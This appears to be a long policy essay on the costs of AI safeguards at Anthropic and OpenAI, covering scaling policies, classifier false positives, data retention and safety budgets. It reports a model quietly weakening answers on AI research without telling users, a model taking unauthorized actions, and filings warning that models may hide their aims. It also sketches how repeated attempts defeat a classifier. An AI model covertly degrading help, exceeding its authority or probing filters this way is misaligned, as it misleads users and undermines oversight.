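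In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when none of the scenarios applied. Appendix A is therefore a minimum, although the wording does not commit Anthropic to pausing in other cases.

In July, version 3.4 kept the text of the three scenarios but changed the threshold that two of them depend on. In version 3.1, progress met the threshold if it was twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Now it must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to the research.

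For example, suppose progress once ran at 100 units a year and would now have slowed to 40 without AI. If AI keeps it at 100, that is 2.5 times the expected rate, which is enough to meet this part of the test under version 3.1. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 200 units a year. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect accelerating progress, and a steady rate may simply continue. The change means that the commitments to delay can take effect later, although their wording is the same.

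### Weighing risk against benefit

OpenAI and Anthropic also use different tests for whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which amounts to a ceiling on risk. Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Two hypothetical models show how the results can differ if the ceiling is $1 billion of expected harm.

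| Model | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Ceiling of $1 billion | Benefit greater than harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful research model | $2 billion | $50 billion | Hold back | Release |
| Minor consumer model | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | Release | Hold back |

Weighing benefits can therefore be the stricter test for a model of little use, but it will usually be more permissive for the most capable models, because their potential benefits are very large. Neither company publishes figures like these, and OpenAI doesn't say how much risk is too much. The people who might be harmed are also often not the ones who benefit.

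Anthropic must meet additional requirements if it concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

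These are useful requirements, particularly the duty to admit that the absolute risk is high. But Anthropic may count its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy among the benefits. A developer that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can treat its commercial success as a benefit to the world. Almost any competitive reason for releasing a model can then become a safety reason too, and outsiders will find it hard to separate the two.

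### Karnofsky's case and the objections

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says he helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, partly to make developers work urgently on safeguards. He now thinks a company should look for the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", which includes delays and lost sales as well as money.

A rule that requires one large security project can leave a company less safe than several smaller projects would for the same amount of pain. Suppose a company can tolerate 60 units of pain. The large project would use all 60 and reduce risk by six units, while three smaller projects would use 20 each and reduce risk by five each, or 15 in total. Karnofsky's criticism of the limits on outbound data follows this logic.

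The weakness of Karnofsky's approach is that a company can use a ratio to rank projects but not to decide how much pain to accept, so it still needs another rule for when it has done enough. Without one, it could pick the three best projects and stop, even if a fourth was well worth doing. The old policy was often inefficient, but it did set a level of safety the company had to reach before it could go ahead.

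Karnofsky also wants to avoid rules that reward a company for not declaring that a threshold has been crossed. Under version 3, a declaration mainly leads to more research, reporting and outside review, which makes it easier for the company to be candid.

Anthropic's record only partly supports this argument. The company activated ASL-3 in 2025 without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold, so the old rule could lead to caution when the cost was bearable. Its November declaration on automated research fits Karnofsky's prediction, but it also shows the drawback of the change, since a declaration is easier to make when it has fewer consequences.

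GovAI's analysis was cautiously favourable. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. They value the new Risk Reports and the roadmap of safety goals, but point out that both still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

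Developers that copy each other's stronger commitments may also copy weaker ones. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI is now rewriting that framework, which will be an early test of whether weaker commitments spread too.

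Another objection is about trust, which was also behind the commenter's complaint about weight security. People may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or defended it in public, because they believed it would stop if it could not make its models safe. Anthropic replies that it always described the policy as a living document and made the change before reaching the levels it could not meet. But if a company can withdraw a promise shortly before it becomes expensive to keep, the promise gives people little protection when they most need it. People will also have less reason to rely on the company's future promises.

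Karnofsky's answer is his argument against pausing alone, which depends on how companies respond to each other.

### A two-company example

In this invented example, companies A and B each earn $100 million a month, and each can adopt a safeguard that costs $10 million a month. A company that adopts it alone also loses $20 million a month in sales to the other. Misuse costs each company an expected $20 million a month in lawsuits and other damage if only one has the safeguard, $30 million if neither does, and nothing if both do. The table shows monthly profit in millions of dollars, with A's first.

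| | B uses the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the safeguard | 90, 90 | 50, 100 |
| A skips it | 100, 50 | 70, 70 |

If B uses the safeguard, A earns 100 by skipping it and 90 by using it. If B skips it, A earns 70 by skipping it and 50 by using it. A therefore does better by skipping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 70 each, although both would have earned 90 if both had used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of situation Anthropic has in mind when it describes a collective action problem.

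The result depends on the numbers, though. If c is the cost of the safeguard and g is the profit a company loses by using it alone, a company prefers to skip it when:

c + g > the harm to itself that the safeguard would prevent

In this example, the safeguard saves a company $20 million if the other company also has one, but only $10 million if the other company doesn't, because attackers can go there instead. That gives three possibilities.

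| Cost plus lost sales (c + g) | What each company prefers |
|---|---|
| Less than $10 million | Use the safeguard whatever the other does |
| Between $10 million and $20 million | Use it only if the other does |
| More than $20 million | Skip it whatever the other does |

Anthropic's classifiers may have moved from one row of the table to another. A safeguard that adds 24% to serving costs and blocks many customers by mistake could be too expensive for a company to adopt alone. If it adds only 1% and rarely blocks customers by mistake, a company might use it even if no rival does. Making safeguards cheaper can solve the problem without any agreement, which supports Karnofsky's interest in business pain. This approach does not work for a safeguard that is inherently expensive, such as a long pause.

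A conditional promise works best in the middle row. Suppose the safeguard costs $5 million and the lost sales come to $10 million. Each company earns 95 if both use it and 90 if it skips while the other uses it, so neither wants to break ranks. But a company that uses it alone earns 65, compared with 70 if neither does. If q is the probability that B will use the safeguard, A should use it when:

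95q + 65(1 − q) > 90q + 70(1 − q)

This simplifies to q > 0.5. Both companies may want to use the safeguard and still skip it because each thinks the other will probably skip it. A promise to match the other company only helps if it raises q, which requires some way to check that the promise is being kept.

In the more expensive case in the first table, the companies also have to detect cheating quickly. Suppose both promise to use the safeguard for a year, and each will drop it for the rest of the year if it catches the other cheating. Compared with cooperating, a company that cheats gains $10 million a month until the other notices, then loses $20 million a month. Cheating pays if it goes unnoticed for more than eight months. If the other company notices after three months, the cheating company gains $30 million and then loses $180 million.

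Some safeguards are fairly easy to check from outside a company. Anyone can ask a chatbot dangerous questions, and professional testers can measure how hard it is to get past the classifiers. Rivals have no similar way to check a company's weight security, its internal monitoring, or whether it avoids grading a model's reasoning during training. Conditional promises are therefore least reliable for safeguards that customers never see, unless independent evaluators can inspect them from inside the companies.

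The example leaves out a good deal. There are more than two developers, some publish their model weights, and governments may intervene. The companies in the example care only about profit, but the leaders of real companies may accept a loss to prevent a disaster.

AI companies have sometimes paused work without waiting for competitors to do the same. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage.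 These pauses show that a company can pause alone despite competition, at least for weeks. They are weaker evidence that a company could pause for the months or years that Anthropic's old policy might have required.

Companies could also try to agree on common limits, although antitrust law may restrict such agreements. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but also call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argue that shared safety standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible yardstick. But 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, which outsiders cannot check, and that OpenAI's chief scientist,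 Jakub Pachocki, concedes the measure is hard to compare between companies.

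## How do safeguards affect products, customers and prices?

Safeguards affect customers mainly by blocking some of their work and placing conditions on their data, and much less by raising prices. Biologists have some of the strongest reasons to complain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company's strict classifiers frustrate them and that rivals advertise more permissive models. Large business customers have had more success than biologists in getting the rules changed. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring these businesses to let it keep their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, but by September it had exempted many of the businesses.

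### Why most blocked requests are harmless

A stricter classifier setting catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The mix also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are dangerous. If b is the base rate, t the share of dangerous requests the classifier catches and f the share of harmless ones it blocks, then:

share of blocked requests that are dangerous = bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)f)

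Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests while blocking 1% of harmless ones (these figures are invented). Out of a million requests, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless, even though it classifies about 99% of all requests correctly.

The next table compares this medium setting with a looser and a stricter one.

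| Setting | Dangerous requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra dangerous one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 1,000 | – |
| Medium | 95 | 10,000 | 600 |
| Strict | 99 | 300,000 | 72,500 |

The strict setting can be the right choice even though it looks absurd. If answering a dangerous request causes $1 million of expected harm and blocking a harmless one costs $1, moving from medium to strict costs $72,500 for each $1 million of harm it prevents. A developer that would bear only 5% of that harm saves itself $50,000, which is less than the $72,500 cost, so it has a commercial reason to stop at medium.

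Blocking harmless requests may also cost the developer far more than the revenue from those requests. A biotechnology company that spends $1 million a year on a model may move its whole account to a rival if a tenth of its requests are blocked. The developer then loses $1 million a year in sales, rather than the $100,000 the blocked requests would have brought in.

### The biology case

Anthropic tried to make each false positive less disruptive by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. It introduced this system in June 2026 with Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 but has more safeguards. Only vetted users can get Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. This happened in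 fewer than 5% of sessions.

That average is a poor guide to biologists' experience, because Fable 5 initially fell back on most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic widened them because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

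Harmless and dangerous biology are hard to separate by topic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. An attacker can describe a weapons project in the same terms.

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. It instead released the model to most customers sooner and gave biologists a worse product. Commercial pressure therefore seems to have made this safeguard stricter, at least at first.

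In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden topics with advice from outside experts, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

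The 85% figure also leaves out missed attacks. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally" still respond to dangerous material, but gave no before-and-after rate. A company can reduce false positives by building a better classifier or by making the existing one less strict, and only the second reduces safety. Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad purposes.

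Researchers blocked by safeguards could be missing a lot. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the protein binders designed by Mythos 5.1 worked in laboratory tests across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. Binders are molecules that attach to a chosen target, and many drugs start with one. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about 20 designs to get ten working binders, instead of 67 to 100.

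Customers lose less if the fallback model is nearly as good, but the safeguard also protects less. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein design test without its safeguards, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. A fallback model that can do almost the same dangerous work needs strict classifiers of its own, so both models may refuse a biologist's request.

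Safeguards can make it awkward to serve scientists. In August, Anthropic announced free and discounted Claude subscriptions for researchers, plus up to $50,000 in credits per project, but it limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models.

OpenAI has the same problem. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A laboratory choosing between the two companies would want to know how often each blocks ordinary professional biology, but neither Anthropic's 85% figure nor OpenAI's statement gives that rate. Claims to be more permissive are therefore hard to check without trying both products.

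Users can at least see a biology fallback and take the question elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on help with AI research that deliberately weakened some answers without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that users should either get the help they ask for or be told that they won't. Their objection is strong even at such a low rate, because an AI researcher who gets a poor answer can't know whether it came from the restriction or an ordinary model error, and may waste days acting on the answer.

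### Access for vetted users

Developers can loosen a classifier more safely for people they have vetted, because a smaller share of those people's requests should be dangerous. If one request in a million from vetted biologists were dangerous, the medium setting in the example would block 10,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one it caught.

Credentials are poor evidence of good intentions. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, put the number of cases at five. That is very few for a product as widely used as Claude, which is consistent with misuse being rare, although Anthropic can count only the cases it notices. But these users were scientists, the group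 that a biology access programme is meant to admit, and a trained scientist can do more with a dangerous answer than a novice can. Vetting therefore has to cover the institution, the project and later use as well as the person's qualifications.

OpenAI's programme is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons and monitors for abuse. Institutions have to ask their account representative for an application, so independent researchers have no obvious way to apply.

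Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos models with safeguards designed for research and drug development. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September, when only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By late November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

The terms are much more detailed in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for professionals.

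| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
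| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

Even at the lowest level, organisations must use multifactor login and replace the keys that give their software access to Claude at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they must stop using long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work.

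These precautions are sensible, because anyone who stole an approved account would get a capable hacking tool. But much of the cost is the same whether a firm has five employees or 5,000, so the rules probably favour large security companies. The rules also limit what those companies can sell. A firm needs separate approval to use Claude for clients, and cannot yet offer a product in which clients prompt the less restricted model themselves.

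Anthropic has also relaxed its rules for everyone else. It said in September that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1. Part of the drop came from a policy change that let people use the model to find flaws in software, though not to write exploits for them.

### Monitoring without keeping customers' data

Banks, law firms and hospitals often ask AI companies for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. This protects confidential information but removes much of the evidence a safety team would use to spot a slow or scattered attack.

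Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(success) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a classifier stops 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The classifier is weak protection against someone who can keep trying, unless the developer notices the pattern and closes the account.

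This example doesn't fully justify storing conversations, though. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers, so a burst of flagged requests from one account could still stand out. The argument for storage is stronger for attacks whose requests each look harmless, such as an espionage campaign spread over many sessions. To recognise those, a person or an automated system has to read the requests together.

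In June 2026 Anthropic began storing all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic promised not to train on the data. Its staff could not read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

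Many customers still found the rule hard to accept. Some handle legal secrets, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and regulations restrict who may see this material. Adding Anthropic to the companies that store their sensitive data could also require them to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts.

In September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design it. Customers can store the records of their AI use in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. When they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate. Customers can opt out of all review by Anthropic employees.

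| | 30-day retention | Zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Nobody | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who examines a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Nobody, once it is gone | The customer's staff |
| Can automated systems look for patterns in stored conversations? | Yes | No | Yes |

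The design works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, the bank has a strong reason to act on the alert. It works less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert goes to the organisation behind it. An attacker who spreads the work over several companies' accounts may also be harder to find when each company holds its own records. The large, regulated businesses that Anthropic designed the system with are unlikely attackers, so these gaps matter less than they would if Anthropic offered the system widely.

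The compromise also moves work to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to use its own staff to handle alerts.

Anthropic dropped its retention requirement for eligible customers before the replacement system was ready. From September, these customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards became available. Anthropic expected to release the system later in the autumn, but it was still unavailable in late November. These customers therefore went at least 12 weeks without either the monitoring that Anthropic had called necessary in June or its replacement.

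*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the reversal to pressure from business customers and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's compromise a month earlier. The reversal is one of the clearest cases of competition weakening a safeguard, although it also led to a design that may eventually preserve most of the monitoring with less risk to privacy.

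Anthropic still sets conditions for customers that want the least restricted models. Organisations in the Cyber Verification Program must accept data retention unless they already have an exemption. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can't use the programme until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available there. Individual subscribers never had a zero-retention option, since Anthropic already stored their conversations.

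### Who pays

No developer publishes the share of its price that pays for safeguards, so the best evidence comes from comparing prices. Anthropic's prices are useful because it sells the same model with different safeguards.

| Model | Who can use it | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Vetted partners | More than $20 | More than $100 |
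| Opus 4.8 | Anyone | About $5 | About $25 |
| Fable 5 | Anyone, with full safeguards | $10 | $50 |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted users, with fewer safeguards | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anyone, with full safeguards | $10 | $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted users, with fewer safeguards | $8 | $40 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, so Anthropic charged no premium for either the additional classifiers ordinary users get or the reduced set vetted users get. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, as *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* noted, but it was also a better model. Mythos Preview was restricted and very expensive. Its successors stayed restricted at less than half the price, which suggests that the restrictions were not the main reason for the original price.

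In September Anthropic also cut the price of cached input (text the model has already processed and stored) by 75%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) confirmed that the base price stayed the same. Anthropic estimated that a typical customer's bill would fall by 25%, which implies that cached input made up about a third of the bill. That saving is much larger than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's newer chat classifiers add to serving costs. Even if Anthropic passed on the full 1%, customers would hardly notice it among the other price changes.

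Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing, reading and moving the data. Storage should be cheap. A customer that used ten billion tokens a month would pay Anthropic at least $100,000 for the model. Storing the text for a month would cost less than a dollar, at an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte. Paying an employee to review the alerts would cost far more than storage, perhaps $12,500 a month.

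A developer loses revenue on flagged requests if it charges less for them. AIxploria's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic didn't bill requests sent to Opus 4.8 at Fable rates, though Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't mention this. If Anthropic charged the Opus price for these requests and they made up 5% of paid usage, its revenue would fall by 2.5%, partly offset by the lower cost of running Opus. Customers would be charged fairly for the weaker model but would still get a worse answer than they wanted.

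Safeguards can reduce a product's quality even for people with no interest in weapons or hacking. In Anthropic's September results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. At least for tasks like those in the test, that is a bigger sacrifice than a 1% rise in serving costs. In the next generation, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on a scientific test was only 0.7 points.

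### Competing with models anyone can download

The maker of a downloadable model can't monitor people who run it on their own computers or stop them from training away its refusals. A company that hosts the model for others can add classifiers and keep logs, though customers who dislike these safeguards can move to another host or run the model themselves.

Monitoring accounts for little of the price difference between downloadable models and the leading closed ones. Suppose a closed model is priced at $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to serve, while a hosting company charges $1 for a downloadable model. Monitoring that adds 1% to the serving cost accounts for four cents of the $9 gap. Even Anthropic's first classifiers, which added about 24%, would account for less than $1. A closed developer that removed its safeguards would still be far more expensive, so it has to compete mainly on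 quality.

Downloadable models have a clearer advantage in privacy and in avoiding false positives. A hospital that runs one on its own machines needs no data retention agreement, and a virologist can use one without a developer's safety filter blocking legitimate questions. If closed developers make their terms too burdensome, some customers will move to models that nobody monitors.

That possibility strengthens the case for compromises such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Suppose a strict retention rule catches 90% of misuse but drives away 30 of every 100 customers, while a milder system catches 80% and drives away five. If misuse is spread evenly among the customers, the strict rule catches 63% of all misuse and the milder system 76%. But attackers have the most reason to choose an unmonitored model, so many of them may leave under either system. A closed developer's main protection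 against those who leave is that its model is more capable than any they can download.

Distillation threatens that protection. A rival collects many of a model's answers and uses them to train its own model, which it may then release without safeguards. Anthropic says some operations use thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new customers of its programming interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning, because doing so exposed the reasoning to copying. The change will break software for a small number of customers when Anthropic extends it to existing accounts. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to accept this disruption, because the change also makes its product harder to copy.

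## How much money, computing power and time do companies give to safety?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a total safety budget. Each has disclosed parts of what it spends, such as how many engineers it moved to security work, but the figures cover different things and can't be combined to show what share of spending goes to safety. OpenAI once promised a safety team a fixed share of its computing power but reportedly did not deliver it.

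The companies have been more open about time. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held back models, and Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some training, usually for weeks. A delay of that length can easily cost more than a year's pay for a few hundred engineers. But outsiders can't see the schedule a company would otherwise have kept, so they can't tell exactly how much time it gave up.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

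In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20%.

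The wording made the pledge hard to check. It applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI started with 100 units, gave the team 20 and doubled its total every year, the team's share would fall to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three, without OpenAI breaking the pledge. OpenAI also set no schedule, so it could have given the team very little at first and still claimed that the rest would come in the fourth year.

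### What the companies have disclosed since

OpenAI's newer figure of 20% is for monitoring its own models and includes no safety research, though it is easy to confuse with the old pledge. Other disclosures differ just as much in what they cover.

| Disclosure | What the figure covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023, for one research programme | Chips bought later and other safety work |
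| OpenAI, 2026: about 20% | Extra computing power for monitoring its own models | Safety research and the monitoring of customers |
| Anthropic, 2026: about 1% | Extra computing power for weapons classifiers in a chat product | Safety research and internal monitoring |
| Anthropic, from April 2026: about 150 people | Product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Existing safety staff |
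| Anthropic, November 2026: more than 100 people | Further engineers due to move to safety work | Existing safety staff |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the first of the two staff moves. Product teams stopped developing new features, and some researchers moved from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, so the move was temporary. Some of the work, such as making the service more reliable, would have been worth doing for customers anyway.

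The second move is part of a wider security effort. Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make its model weights harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

Only a description is available for Anthropic as a whole. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. He gives no number, and a number would mean little without a definition of what it includes.

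Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing power. It uses 50 for research on alignment (making models do what people intend), 40 for monitoring its own agents and 3 for classifiers in its products. It could report that 5% of its computing power goes to safety research, or that 9.3% goes to safety. If it also counted 100 units of training that teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, it could report 19.3%. All three figures would be true, but the last would include work the developer has to do to sell the product.

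### Revenue, losses and a stock market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and raised about $81 billion at $83 a share. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

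Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, reviews Anthropic's finances in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An S-1 is the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and its adjusted operating margin was 11%. It had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

Anthropic can therefore afford more safety staff, although experienced people, chips and time are much scarcer than cash. If the about 250 engineers in its two moves each cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), they would cost $250 million in total, less than 0.4% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

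Delays are harder to afford because Anthropic has committed to large payments for computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic owes these payments whether or not it has a new model on sale. If a delay cut quarterly revenue by 5% while costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose $840 million, or about 45% of its adjusted operating profit for the quarter.

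The share price adds to the pressure. Anthropic's $1.75 trillion valuation was about 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. That price makes sense only if investors expect the company to grow very quickly, and releasing a model late puts that growth in doubt.

OpenAI is less able to afford a delay. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year and had barely changed in two months. OpenAI needs investors to pay for any delay, and it has to persuade them while a rival is growing faster. Google can pay for its models out of advertising profits, so one late release matters less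 to it.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic says on the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

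This status gives directors legal protection if they accept lower profits for the sake of safety. It does not specify how much profit they should give up, and a board that never delayed a model could also say that it had balanced these interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the status could lead some investors to value the shares less. Demand for the shares was strong anyway, but nobody knows what an ordinary company with the same business would have been worth.

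About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing deal with risks to the business, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they increasingly carry out. Its models have also become better at hiding their aims, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports another warning that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

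Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't show how much Anthropic would spend to prevent any of these outcomes. Anthropic says that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, which helps explain why commercial incentives fall short. Stockholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and other people bear any harm beyond what the company and its insurers can pay for. The company's owners would therefore bear a smaller share of the harm in a larger disaster.

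Mowshowitz finds Anthropic much less forthcoming about the cost of safety. In his reading, the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices to reduce it, so as to look as much like a normal business as possible. It presents slowing down as something the whole industry would do, rather than Anthropic alone. It also tells investors that its plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

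Five weeks after filing this document, Anthropic announced that it had, on its own, delayed its next model. That was more cautious than investors would have expected from Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, though a delay of some weeks is a much smaller step than giving up the plan.

The filing also covers the 30-day data retention rule for Anthropic's most capable models. This is a rare case of a company discussing a specific safeguard with investors as a business problem. Mowshowitz lists the rule as one of several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with models that people disliked and strong competition from OpenAI, but he does not separate their effects.

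### Who can protect a costly decision?

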